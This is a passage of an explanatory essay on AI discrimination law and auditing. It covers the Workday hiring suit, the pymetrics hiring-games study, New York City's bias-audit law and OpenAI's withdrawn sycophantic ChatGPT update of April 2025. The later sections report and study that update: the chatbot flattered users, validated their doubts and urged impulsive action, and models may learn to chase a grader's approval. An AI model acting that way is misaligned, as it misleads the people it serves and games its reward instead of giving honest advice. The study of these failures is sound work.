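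Charles River Associates' *Workday Case Shows Auditing AI Hiring Tools Is Crucial* (2025) describes "replay tests", which an expert could run with access to a model and some past applications. The evaluator changes an applicant's race, sex or age indicator, keeps the qualifications the same, and runs the application through the model again. If the score changes, that is direct evidence that the indicator affected it. An unchanged score does not show that age has no effect, because a model that never receives an applicant's age can still respond to a graduation year. The evaluator would have to change the graduation year too, and perhaps the length of the work history, though that may be a real qualification.

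### Job-relatedness and a better model

If the plaintiffs prove that a feature caused a disparity, Workday would have to show that the feature is job related. Workday says its technology "looks only at job qualifications". Matching the skills in a résumé with those in a job posting seems relevant but could misjudge applicants, because the posting may ask for skills the job does not need, and the software may recognise a skill only when the applicant uses the expected words.

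A stronger defence would be a study showing that people with higher scores went on to do better work. As in the hospital, it matters what the model learned to predict. According to Columbus' BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026), the plaintiffs allege that Workday trains its AI on information about employers' existing workforces, which Workday disputes. A model trained that way could be very accurate at finding people who resemble current staff, but that would not show they are better at the job. Workday would also need evidence for many kinds of work. The defence under Title VII requires a practice to be job related "for the position in question", so a study of accountants would not justify using the same score for nurses.

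The defence is easier in the age claim. Under the age statute, an employer only has to show that it relied on a reasonable factor other than age, and a claimant cannot win by pointing to a less harmful alternative.

Under Title VII, the claimant can win by showing that the employer refused to adopt an equally effective alternative with less disparate impact. The hospital case suggests that finding such an alternative is realistic for machine learning, since models with similar accuracy selected very different shares of Black patients. An expert might retrain a screening model on job performance instead of past hiring, or remove an input that adds little accuracy, and then test the old and new models on the same applications. If 70 of the top 100 applicants chosen by each model turned out to be good employees, but the impact ratio was 0.65 for the old model and 0.85 for the new one, an employer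 that still refused to switch would probably lose.

It is hard to find out how many would be good employees. Employers have performance records only for people they hired, and the new model's advantage comes partly from choosing people the old one rejected. The expert could estimate how those people would have performed, or an employer could try both models on new applicants and track the results. But a plaintiff can't order an employer to run that experiment, and an employer being sued has little reason to volunteer.

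### The Justice Department's opinion of June 2026

The federal government has turned against disparate-impact claims. In April 2025 President Trump issued an executive order telling agencies to make enforcing disparate-impact liability a low priority, as JURIST's *DOJ legal opinion challenges EEOC ‘disparate impact’ policies* notes. In February 2026 the EEOC's chair, Andrea Lucas, asked the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch, whether the EEOC's approach was constitutional. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (June 9, 2026) concludes that the approach is unconstitutional.

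The office observes that nearly every job qualification burdens one group more than another. An employer who fears liability for unequal results therefore has a reason to monitor the racial make-up of its hires and change its hiring methods to alter that make-up. The office considers this racial discrimination, and its main example is the firefighter exam that New Haven discarded. It argues that the government may not pressure employers into discrimination that the Constitution bars the government from practising.

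The office does not conclude that Title VII's disparate-impact provisions are void. It reads them as a way to detect hidden intent, so that unequal results lead to liability only when they strongly suggest deliberate discrimination. It takes this approach from *Louisiana v. Callais*, a 2026 decision in which the Supreme Court interpreted the Voting Rights Act similarly. The result is a harder version of each step for the claimant:

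- **Cause:** The claimant must show that the practice itself caused the disparity, and must allege facts that make this plausible from the outset.
- **Job-relatedness:** The employer needs only a rational link to a valid business purpose. The office presumes that aptitude tests, background checks and high school graduation requirements are job related.
- **Alternatives:** The claimant's alternative must work equally well without costing more. If its cost or effectiveness is reasonably debatable, the employer wins.

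The office also rejects the EEOC's standards for proving that a test predicts job performance. It counts 34 "essential" items that an employer has to document for one type of study.

The worry about incentives has some support in earlier law. In 2015 the Supreme Court warned that liability based only on a statistical disparity would raise serious constitutional questions. But Title VII already requires more than a disparity to establish liability.

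The opinion is harder to reconcile with *Griggs*. Duke Power required a high school diploma and aptitude tests, and the Court struck down both requirements. The office replies that there was at least a serious risk of intentional discrimination at Duke Power, although the lower courts had found none. But the Court wrote that Congress had aimed the law at "the consequences of employment practices, not simply the motivation", and it did not rest its decision on a suspicion of intent.

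JURIST quotes several former Justice Department civil rights lawyers who objected. Regan Rush complained that it recognises discrimination only "when someone openly admits to it". That is an exaggeration, because the office accepts statistics as evidence of intent. Stacey Young's objection, that discriminatory outcomes do not always come from explicit animus, applies better to machine learning. A vendor can train a model on biased hiring records in good faith, never notice the result, and harm more applicants than a prejudiced recruiter could. Under the office's reading, that vendor would rarely be liable. If Lin adopted that reading, the race and sex claims in *Mobley* would probably fail, since she has already found that Mobley did not adequately allege intent.

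The judge in *Mobley* does not have to adopt the Justice Department's opinion. According to Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact*, the opinion binds only the EEOC. National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) notes that it neither amends Title VII nor ends private or state-law claims. Courts interpret the statute for themselves, and applicants can sue without the EEOC's support. The opinion also expressly does not address the age statute, so its argument does not cover the age-discrimination claim that 15,000 people have joined.

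The opinion has nonetheless changed what workers can expect from the EEOC. In 2024 the agency argued that a company like Workday could be liable. Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026) reports that the agency rescinded two documents, both nearly 40 years old, on June 30, 2026, three weeks after the opinion. It also reports that former agency leaders consider the opinion a risk to employers. An employer that stopped checking its hiring tools because of the opinion could still lose a private suit.

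### State laws

States can ban disparate impact under their own laws, whatever the federal government decides to enforce. California has done so for decades, and its regulations on automated hiring systems took effect on October 1, 2025. They make an employer's bias testing, or lack of it, relevant to a discrimination claim, and require employers to keep data from such systems for four years. If the regulations had applied nationally from the start of *Mobley*, the plaintiffs might have found records more easily.

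An amendment to the Illinois Human Rights Act took effect on January 1, 2026. It bars employers from using AI in hiring and other employment decisions if the AI has the effect of discriminating against a protected group, and from using zip codes as a proxy for such a group. Employers must also tell people when they use AI for these decisions.

Colorado's rules are the least settled. A 2024 act required developers and users of "high-risk" AI systems to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. In 2025 legislators postponed its start from February 2026 to June 30, 2026, to give themselves time to rework it. Descriptions of the 2024 text may be out of date, so employers need to check the current statute.

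Other places have chosen narrower rules. Since October 1, 2026, Connecticut has barred employers from using AI as a defence against discrimination claims, according to Mills (2026) in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*. New York City requires bias audits of some hiring tools.

### A screener that is wrong about everyone

Suppose a screening program cannot read two-column résumés, so it finds no skills in them and rates every such applicant "low". If all groups use that layout equally often, the impact ratio is close to 1 and nobody has a disparate-impact claim. Most American employers can reject an applicant for a foolish reason as long as it is lawful.

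An error like this does more damage when many employers use the same software, because the program may make the same mistake every time. If 100 recruiters each have their own quirks, an applicant whom one of them misjudges may do better with the next. Mobley's record is what we would expect either from a tool that discriminates by race, age or disability or from one that misreads his particular résumé. He would be out of work in both cases, but he would have a claim only if the tool discriminates.

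An alignment researcher would first examine the program's target and whether its scores identify people who can do the job, and then compare groups. The scores could fail to identify capable people in every group. Removing a disparity would not necessarily improve the program either. If it finds 60% of the qualified younger applicants and 40% of the qualified older ones, a vendor could equalise the rates by lowering the first to 40%. The older applicants would be no better off, and employers would miss more good candidates.

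## The pymetrics hiring games and New York City's bias audit

The plaintiffs in *Mobley* are still trying to find out how Workday's software treated applicants at hundreds of employers, but researchers have already obtained records of that kind from another vendor, pymetrics, which screened job applicants with online games. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) studied 4,197,168 applications that 3,372,132 people made to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. The vendor's recommendations passed the four-fifths rule when all the applications were combined, but about one in ten positions failed it for Black applicants when each was tested separately.

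New York City requires employers to commission a yearly bias audit of hiring tools like this one. Its rules allow the auditor to add the applications together.

### Training a model on current employees

pymetrics built 16 games to measure traits such as processing speed, trust, altruism, planning ability and willingness to take risks. Each applicant played 12 or 16 of them, and the software turned their play into a long list of numbers. If the same person applied for another position that pymetrics screened within 330 days, the company reused those numbers. One sitting could therefore count towards every application a person made for most of a year.

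For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish at least 50 of the employer's current employees in the role from players picked at random from the pymetrics database. The model then gave each applicant a score between 0 and 1 and recommended those who scored above 0.5. On average, the models recommended 58.2% of applicants. Employers made the final decisions, but the average position drew 2,404 applications, so a recruiter probably never looked at most of the applicants the model did not recommend.

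The models therefore learned to find people who play like current staff. Neither set of examples consisted of people who had done the job badly, so even if an employer chose its best workers as the positive examples, the model would learn how they differ from random players, not from their weaker colleagues. If a bank's analysts play cautiously, the model will favour cautious applicants, whether caution makes a better analyst or is just common among people who go into banking. The hospital algorithm had a similar problem, since it accurately predicted something other than what the hospital wanted to know.

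### From a ratio of 0.90 to 82 failing positions

Across all positions, the models recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants. The impact ratio is 52.5 / 58.3 = 0.90, which is above 0.8. Researchers at pymetrics had published a similar analysis and found no disparity large enough to prompt scrutiny under American law.

Bommasani and colleagues argue that this is the wrong test, because federal guidance applies the four-fifths rule to each job. They imagine a vendor that recommends only men as doctors and only women as nurses. The vendor could recommend men and women at the same overall rate, but the process would clearly be unfair.

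They counted a position as having adverse impact on a group if it met two conditions. The group's impact ratio had to be below 0.8, and the gap had to be too large to put down to chance. For the second condition they used a standard test:

z = (s₁ − s₂) / √( p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂) )

Here s₁ and s₂ are the selection rates of the most selected group and the group of interest, n₁ and n₂ are their numbers of applicants, and p is the selection rate for both groups together. A z of 1.96 or more counts as statistically significant. Suppose 60 of 100 white applicants and 40 of 100 Black applicants are recommended for a position. The ratio is 0.67 and z is 2.83, so the position fails. If 6 of 10 white applicants and 4 of 10 Black applicants are recommended, the ratio is the same but z is 0.89, so the position does not fail.

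Testing hundreds of positions will flag some by chance, so the researchers applied the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, a stricter threshold that keeps the expected share of false alarms among the flagged positions to 5% or less. They tested only positions where at least 30 applicants had reported their race.

| Group | Pooled selection rate | Pooled impact ratio | Positions tested | Positions with adverse impact | Share of the group's applications that went to them |
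|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 52.5% | 0.90 | 772 | 82 (10.6%) | 25.9% |
| Asian | 53.3% | 0.91 | 883 | 47 (5.3%) | 14.7% |
| Hispanic | 56.8% | 0.97 | 748 | 6 (0.8%) | 1.6% |
| White | 58.3% | 1.00 | 877 | 4 (0.5%) | 0.8% |

Without the correction, 136 positions (17.6%) would have failed for Black applicants. With it, 82 still fail, and these received 39,986 applications from Black people. If Black applicants to those positions had been recommended at the same rate as the most selected group, another 11,513 of these applications would have succeeded. That is an average gap of about 29 percentage points, five times the gap in the pooled figures.

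The failing positions make up 10.6% of those tested but received 25.9% of Black applicants' applications, so they drew more applications than average. This is partly because the test detects a disparity more easily when a position has many applicants. It will have missed some positions with few applicants and a real disparity.

Sex made much less difference. Only 1.75% of positions had adverse impact on women, and a single position had adverse impact on men.

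### How pooling hides a disparity

Pooling results across positions can hide a disparity because opposite results cancel, a problem that also affects average bias scores for reward models. Suppose one position recommends 40 of 100 Black applicants and 60 of 100 white applicants, while another recommends 65 of 100 and 57 of 100. The first position fails badly, with a ratio of 0.67. Together they recommend 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.5% of white applicants, which raises the ratio to 0.90, although the second position's results do not help the Black applicants who lost out at the first.

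A disparity can also disappear when every position disadvantages the same group, if that group applies more often to positions that are easy to get. In this invented example, both positions have a ratio of 0.75.

| | Black applicants recommended | White applicants recommended | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easier position | 48 of 80 (60%) | 40 of 50 (80%) | 0.75 |
| Harder position | 6 of 20 (30%) | 20 of 50 (40%) | 0.75 |
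| Pooled | 54 of 100 (54%) | 60 of 100 (60%) | 0.90 |

In the real data, combined ratios could still hide adverse impact when positions were grouped by occupation. In computing and mathematical jobs, 16.7% of the positions tested had adverse impact on Black applicants, but the ratio for the whole group was 0.81, just above the 0.8 threshold. Architecture and engineering was the only group whose combined ratios fell below the threshold, at 0.65 for Black applicants and 0.79 for Asian applicants.

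### Disparities without demographic inputs

Race can affect an applicant's score even though a record of how someone plays a game contains no name, school or postcode. Any feature of play that differs between groups can become a proxy variable if it also helps to separate current employees from random players. Suppose an employer's staff played the games on office computers, and people who play on phones respond more slowly. The model would learn to reward speed. If Black applicants played on phones more often than white applicants, the model would recommend a smaller share of them, even though it had no information about race and the delay had nothing to do with the work.

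That example is only an illustration, since Bommasani and colleagues did not trace the disparities to particular games. A discrimination lawyer would not need to know which games caused them, because an employer's use of one model with one cutoff is fairly clearly a particular practice.

pymetrics knew about this risk and tried to remove disparities from every model before employers used it. In a study that the company funded, outside researchers inspected seven models and confirmed that the training process had constrained them to avoid adverse impact. In general, a constraint like this makes the training program give up some accuracy in exchange for similar selection rates in a sample of people whose race and sex are known.

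Nobody has tested why the disparities appeared anyway, but one likely reason is that the constraint holds only for the people in the sample, and the applicants for a given position may differ from them. Suppose a model recommends 50% of Black players and 55% of white players in the sample, a ratio of 0.91. The employer then advertises through a few universities and a staff referral scheme, and among the people who apply, the same model recommends 40% and 58%, a ratio of 0.69. An alignment researcher would recognise the mistake of relying on an audit distribution that differs from the cases the model is used on.

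Small samples could also be the cause. If a sample includes 40 Black players and the model recommends 20 of them, its true recommendation rate for Black players could plausibly be anywhere from 35% to 65%. The outside researchers also looked at only seven models, and some of the others may have been less tightly constrained.

### What the hiring data leave open

Race is missing for about 60% of the applicants. The researchers think they undercounted the harm because they left out affected applicants who did not report their race and positions where too few people did. They are probably right about the number of people affected, but the ratios could be too high or too low if the applicants who reported their race performed differently from those who didn't.

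The data also come from around the world. The United States was the most common country of residence given, but only 16% of applicants named it, over half gave no country, and the most common city was London. The four-fifths rule is an American standard, so a London position that fails it is evidence of a disparity, not of a breach of Title VII.

Even for American jobs, the study addresses only the first step of a disparate-impact claim. The researchers had no information on whether the games predicted job performance and could not tell whether pymetrics could have built an equally useful model with less disparity. The records end in 2022, the year another company acquired pymetrics. Game scores may also behave differently from the résumé screening at issue in *Mobley*.

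### Rejection by every model

Many employers bought their models from pymetrics, so the researchers could also check whether the same people kept failing. About 84% of applicants applied to only one position. Of those who applied to four, 10% got no recommendation. Of those who applied to exactly ten, 4% got none, but this is only about 21 of 522 people.

Some people will be rejected repeatedly by chance. To estimate how many, the researchers calculated how often randomly chosen applicants, one for each position, would all have been rejected. As a rough guide, the models rejected 41.8% of applications overall, and four independent decisions at that rate would all be rejections about 3% of the time (0.418⁴). The researchers used the actual rate for each position and found more repeated rejection than chance would produce, for every number of applications they examined.

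Part of the reason is that an applicant's stored game results were reused across employers. Different companies shared 42 of the models, and an applicant gets the same score from the same model every time, but few people applied to two employers that shared a model. More often, the models were different but gave similar weight to the same stored results. A person who played badly because of a headache would carry that result from one employer to the next.

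For comparison, the researchers used an experiment in which the economists Patrick Kline, Evan Rose and Christopher Walters sent about 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large American companies. Repeated rejections were about as common as they would be if each company decided independently. Bommasani and colleagues take this as a sign that the excess in their own data comes from relying on one vendor. But the economists designed their fictitious applicants to be equally appealing, which weakens the comparison. Real applicants differ in ability, and a weak candidate might fail everywhere even if every employer used its own method. Without a measure of ability, the researchers cannot separate the two explanations.

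The researchers also asked pymetrics to run a random sample of applicants through 495 models, whether or not those people had applied for the jobs. Each of the 939 people with usable results was recommended by at least 52 models, but they would still have to find the right jobs. If people applied only to positions that attracted similar applicants, they would need 25 applications to bring the risk of total rejection below 0.1%, compared with ten if the models' decisions were independent.

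Even if the repeated failures fell mainly on one protected group, each employer would be responsible only for its own position. The vendor could see the pattern, but no single employer could see it in its own records.

### What Local Law 144 requires

New York City's Local Law 144, passed in 2021, bars employers from using an "automated employment decision tool" for hiring or promotion in the city unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. It was the first law of its kind in the country, according to the New York City Public Advocate's *Artificially Inevitable* (2026). The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) began enforcing it on July 5, 2023.

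The law defines such a tool narrowly. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), it covers software that an employer relies on exclusively, weighs more heavily than any other criterion, or uses to overrule a human judgment. If a recruiter gives a game score the same weight as an interview, the employer can argue that the law does not apply.

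The auditor calculates selection rates and impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two, such as Hispanic women. The audit does not cover age or disability, so it would provide no evidence about the age claim in *Mobley*. If a tool produces scores instead of selecting people, the auditor uses the share of each group that scored above the median. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) points out that employers set their own cutoffs, which may be far from the median. For example, if 500 of 1,000 men and 500 of 1,000 women score above the median, the ratio is 1. But if the employer interviews only the top 200, and 140 of them are men, the ratio for women is 60 / 140 = 0.43.

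The auditor must be independent. DLA Piper's *New York City set to enforce AI law* says that this excludes anyone who was involved in using, developing or distributing the tool, or who has a financial interest in the employer or the vendor. The employer must then publish a summary of the results on its website, including the number of people left out because their race or sex is unknown. It must also tell candidates that it uses the tool. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer that publishes a ratio of 0.5 has complied, although it may have given a claimant useful evidence under another law.

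Auditors normally use historical data, and they may combine data from several employers and several kinds of job. Pooling data this way made pymetrics's recommendations look unproblematic. Even the combinations of race and sex that Bommasani and colleagues studied would have passed a pooled audit. The lowest selection rate, 51.9% for Asian women, was 0.89 times the highest, 58.3% for white men. The researchers recommend that regulators require a separate test for each position.

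### What employers published

For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators checked the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. An outsider cannot tell how many of the other employers broke the law, because an employer that has posted nothing may not use an automated hiring tool, may have decided that its tool falls outside the law's definition, or may be ignoring the law. The title refers to this uncertainty.

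Gerchick and colleagues spent more than a year looking for audits and found 116, in 44 reports published up to early November 2024. They found audits for about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. Some employers did publish unflattering results, and 53% of the audits included at least one impact ratio below 0.8. But in 62% of the audits, the researchers could not identify the job the results described. Several companies, among them JetBlue and Pfizer, appeared to have posted results from the same underlying analysis of tools from the vendor HireVue, so applicants could not tell what results the tools had produced at the company they were applying to.

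The law allows invented "test data" when there isn't enough historical data, and 16% of the reports relied on it. One audit used a random-number function to generate scores for made-up applicants. Another used test data in which every group had the same selection rate.

Missing information about race and sex was a bigger problem, affecting 83% of the audits. Suppose a tool selects 50 of 100 Black applicants and 55% of white applicants, a ratio of 0.91, and another 25 applicants did not report their race. If all 25 were Black and the tool selected none of them, the rate for Black applicants would be 50 / 125 = 40% and the ratio would be 0.73. If it selected all 25, the rate would be 60%, higher than the rate for white applicants. Using extreme assumptions like these, Gerchick and colleagues found that 70% of the ratios they could check might really be below 0.8. Under the more realistic assumption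 that the missing applicants had the same racial and sex mix as the others, the figure was 28%, which still leaves many apparently good results in doubt.

### Enforcement

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller called the city's enforcement of the law "ineffective". DCWP relied mainly on complaints, and Hoodline (2026) reports that it received only two about these tools during the audit period, July 2023 to June 2025. One reason may be that complaints were lost. According to DLA Piper, 75% of the test calls that the comptroller's staff made to the city's 311 hotline never reached the department.

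DCWP had also reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and identified one problem, where the comptroller's staff, looking at the same companies, identified at least 17 potential problems. DCWP had not consulted the city's technology office, which could have helped it judge technical questions. It has since agreed to most of the comptroller's recommendations, including better handling of complaints and, where appropriate, demonstrations of the tools.

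Penalties start at $375 and rise to $1,500 for a third violation, and each day of use counts as a separate violation. An employer that used an unaudited tool for 100 days would owe less than $150,000, which is not much for a company that receives thousands of applications per job. Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action when they published their study in 2025.

The law remains in force, and the department is now under more aggressive leadership. Sam Levine, a former head of consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, has run it for most of 2026 with more money, more staff and a new research and analytics division, according to WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026). The law firm advises companies to inventory their automated hiring tools. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026) reports that Levine's strategy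 for AI emphasises enforcing existing laws. If the department follows through, more employers will probably publish audits, but the audits will contain the same calculations.

### A coin toss would pass

An employer that replaced its screening model with a coin toss could publish excellent audit results even though it would be hiring at random. About half of every group would pass, so every impact ratio would be close to 1.

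Local Law 144 does not require auditors to check whether a score predicts job performance, look for a less discriminatory alternative, or find out what happened to the people the tool turned down. The city borrowed the audit's calculation from the first step of a disparate-impact claim but left out the second step, job-relatedness.

Checking whether the pymetrics models predicted job performance would have required a different kind of study. An employer could have hired some applicants without regard to their game scores, waited a year, and compared their work. If 70% of the recommended hires and 68% of the others had done well, the scores would have been almost useless for predicting performance, and thousands of people would have lost their chance at a job for no good reason. If the figures had been 70% and 40%, the employer would have had a reason to keep the games and a much stronger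 defence in court.

An alignment researcher would want to repeat that study after the model had been in use for a while. Once an employer has hired on a model's recommendations, its staff include people who were hired because they played the games in a way the model scored highly. If the vendor then trains a new model on those employees, the new model will learn to score that way of playing highly too, along with whatever the job requires. It may separate staff from random players more accurately than the old model did, even if the staff are no better at their jobs.

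## The flattering ChatGPT update of April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI released a version of its chatbot, ChatGPT, that praised its users and agreed with them so readily that the company withdrew it within days. To an alignment researcher, this was sycophancy produced by a badly chosen reward. A discrimination lawyer would have struggled to find a claim in it, because nobody had been denied a place in a program or a chance at a job, as people had in the hospital and hiring cases. When 42 American attorneys general took up the problem of flattering chatbots later that year, they relied on consumer-protection and product-safety law.

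### From release to rollback

OpenAI began releasing the update to GPT-4o, the model that then ran ChatGPT, on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. Staff watched usage and feedback over the weekend and by Sunday could see that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night they changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a chatbot receives before each conversation, to tone down the model's behavior. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

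OpenAI published two accounts of the update to ChatGPT, which 500 million people used each week at the time. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* appeared on April 29 and called the model's answers "overly supportive but disingenuous". *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) followed on May 2 with more detail. Besides flattering people, the model had validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

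### How thumbs-up ratings taught flattery

OpenAI trains its updates by reinforcement learning on several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. Developers weight each signal, and the combination determines what the model learns. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. It also included fresher data and changes to the model's memory. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

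An invented example shows how this can happen. A user plans to put his savings into a restaurant and asks ChatGPT for its opinion. A frank answer points out that his budget leaves out the rent. A flattering answer calls the plan brave. Each answer gets a primary score for quality and a thumbs score for how well users like answers of that kind, and training uses the total:

total reward = primary score + w × thumbs score

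| Answer | Primary score | Thumbs score | Total if w = 0.5 | Total if w = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frank | 8 | 6 | 11 | 17 |
| Flattering | 6 | 8 | 10 | 18 |

The frank answer scores higher when w is below 1, and the flattering answer scores higher when w is above 1. Raising w above 1 therefore causes training to make flattering answers more likely, even though the two answers and how much users like them haven't changed.

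Users click the button moments after reading an answer, but the restaurant may take a year to fail. In its first account, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Experiments confirm that immediate ratings favour flattery. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that people rated flattering replies 9% to 15% higher in quality than critical ones and were 13% more willing to come back for similar advice.

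In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), 500 people talked to three unlabelled chatbots, one flattering, one neutral and one challenging. The flattering one was the chatbot that 54.6% would most like to keep talking to. They tended to say it understood them best and was easiest to talk to. People who chose the challenging one were more likely to say it gave the most objective advice.

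Users are one source of the problem, but reward models trained on other people's judgments can also favour agreement, and researchers now score them on this tendency. A model can flatter without aiming to please anyone, although some experiments suggest that training can teach models to pursue a grader's approval.

### Why the update passed its tests

Before release, OpenAI tested the model with offline evaluations, fixed sets of questions on subjects such as mathematics, coding and general usefulness, and the results generally looked good. OpenAI then gave the model to a small number of users in an A/B test, which compares two versions of a product on different users. Those who tried the new model seemed to like it.

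The A/B test measured thumbs ratings, preferences between answers shown side by side, and usage. These are all forms of approval, which the new reward signal had trained the model to win. Such a model should do well on the test even if its advice is no better, so the result was weak evidence that the advice had improved.

Staff who specialise in model behaviour had also talked to the model, and some said it felt slightly off. They were more worried about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy, although the company had been discussing that risk for a while. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI chose to rely on good numbers from users over a vague complaint from experts, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

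OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to treat behavioural problems such as deception and unreliability as reasons to block a launch. It said it would act on experts' impressions even when A/B tests looked good, and might let volunteers try some updates before release. These changes would help with flattery that somebody notices, but they do less about the incentive to flatter. A company that wants people to keep using its chatbot still has a reason to give them answers they like.

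### What flattery does to users

Cheng and colleagues first measured how common flattery was in 11 AI models. On average, the models endorsed what users had done 49% more often than people did. The researchers also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had decided that the writer was at fault in every one, but the models took the writer's side 51% of the time.

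They then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the most realistic one, 800 participants recalled a real conflict from their own lives and discussed it with a chatbot set up either to endorse their actions or not. On a seven-point scale, people who talked to the flattering version rated themselves about one point more in the right, and half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. In letters to the other person, half of the participants who had received flattery apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of the rest.

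The flattering chatbot was compared with one that disapproved of what users had done, so criticism may have caused part of the gap by making people more contrite. Ibrahim and colleagues avoided this problem by including a neutral chatbot that offered several perspectives without taking sides. For three weeks, 1,364 people either discussed personal matters with an assigned chatbot every other day or used none. At the end, users of the flattering chatbot rated their satisfaction with their real-life social interactions at 5.51 out of 7, against 5.70 for users of the neutral one, though they did not spend less time with other people. The effect was small and the measure exploratory, but small effects matter more when hundreds of millions of people use a product.

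### No comparator and no adverse decision

None of this amounts to discrimination if the chatbot flatters everyone equally, because disparate treatment and disparate impact both require a comparison. We could calculate an impact ratio by counting a frank answer as the favourable outcome. If an update cuts the share of frank answers from 60% to 30% for both men and women, the ratio stays at 1, although both groups now get half as many frank answers.

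There is also no adverse decision. Title VII covers hiring, firing, pay and other terms of employment, and a chatbot decides none of these when it answers a man's question about his restaurant. European law on race and sex discrimination extends to many services, so a European claimant would not need to have lost a job, but would still have to identify somebody who fared better.

More serious harm does not strengthen the claim. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026), a modelling paper, notes that the Human Line Project has documented almost 300 cases in which long conversations with chatbots left people convinced of outlandish beliefs. The paper's main result is that sycophancy can cause such beliefs even in a simulated user who reasons perfectly from the evidence.

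A flattering chatbot can mislead even a user who reasons well, as a simplified calculation shows. A user thinks there is a 10% chance that he has discovered a new law of physics. He assumes that each encouraging reply is twice as likely if he is right as if he is wrong. After five such replies, the odds that he is right have risen from 1:9 to 32:9, so he should be 78% confident. But if the chatbot would have encouraged him whether or not he was right, the replies were not evidence that he was right. Anyone could make this mistake, whatever their race, sex or health.

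### Does the chatbot flatter some groups more?

The claim could become viable again if a protected group received more flattery than others or was harmed more by it. The evidence so far differs a good deal between identity, language and mental health.

In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) collected two weeks of real chatbot conversations from each of 38 American students. They then asked five models for advice about situations in which the person asking had behaved badly, with and without information about a student. Adding a profile distilled from the student's conversations increased how often Gemini 2.5 Pro found no fault with the user by an estimated 45 percentage points, from a starting rate of 30%. GPT 5.1 showed no significant change. The increases were not significantly associated with the students' gender or political views,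 but a sample with 19 men and 17 women could easily miss a moderate difference. The analysis did not compare racial groups.

OpenAI had seen cases in which memory made sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence of a broad increase. A chatbot with memory can learn its users' religion, age or illnesses without asking, so an auditor who tests only new accounts could miss any difference that depends on these details.

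Cheng and colleagues tested the effects of flattery on much larger samples. Their results held after they accounted for demographic traits, and they did not find that these traits made people significantly more or less susceptible. Gender did affect how people rated the chatbots in general, but that is separate from how susceptible they were to flattery. These experiments are fairly good evidence that the harm is widespread, but weaker evidence that it is equal across groups, because detecting a difference between groups takes many more participants than detecting an overall effect.

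The gaps between languages are larger. In *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure*, Shah, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested six fairly small open models in 38 languages. They gave each model a user's opinion and two prepared replies, one agreeing and one not, and calculated which reply the model assigned a higher probability. The models favored the agreeing reply more often in languages almost absent from their training, such as Khmer, Lao and Burmese, than in widely used ones. The gap ranged from 11 to 36 percentage points and was about as wide for dangerous topics as for harmless ones.

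This method does not record what a chatbot would write. A model may also agree in Khmer because it lacks the relevant information, rather than because it is deferring to the user. Pokharel and Agrawal (2026), in *Disentangling Robustness and Sycophancy in Multilingual LLMs*, separated these causes by asking factual questions first and then objecting to the answers, for example by saying that most people disagreed. The table shows how often three models abandoned a correct answer to questions about common misconceptions.

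| Model | English | Japanese | Average of six languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51% | 47% | 49% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 64% | 10% | 35% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 26% | 23% | 21% |

Qwen gave in most often in English, the language in which it had the most knowledge. The other two models differed much less between these languages. All six languages in the test are widely used, so the results do not contradict the finding about Khmer, but they show that English speakers do not always get the franker chatbot. *Investigating the Influence of Language on Sycophantic Behavior of Multilingual LLMs* (2026) also found that sycophancy in three older commercial models varied by language.

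A lawyer could use a gap of this kind in a Title VII case. Title VII does not list language as a protected characteristic, but it does list national origin, and language is a close proxy for that. If an employer used a chatbot to advise staff on safety, and the chatbot accepted mistaken ideas about machinery more often from Burmese speakers, the adverse effect would fall on a protected group. The lawyer would need measurements of that chatbot, since results for small open models would not prove anything about it.

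### Mental health

A serious mental illness can count as a disability, so a disparate-impact claim is conceivable here too. A chatbot that flatters all users equally might still do more harm to those with such an illness. If it agrees with half of all mistaken beliefs, most users might only lose an argument, but a user with psychosis who believes that his neighbours are spying on him could end up in hospital.

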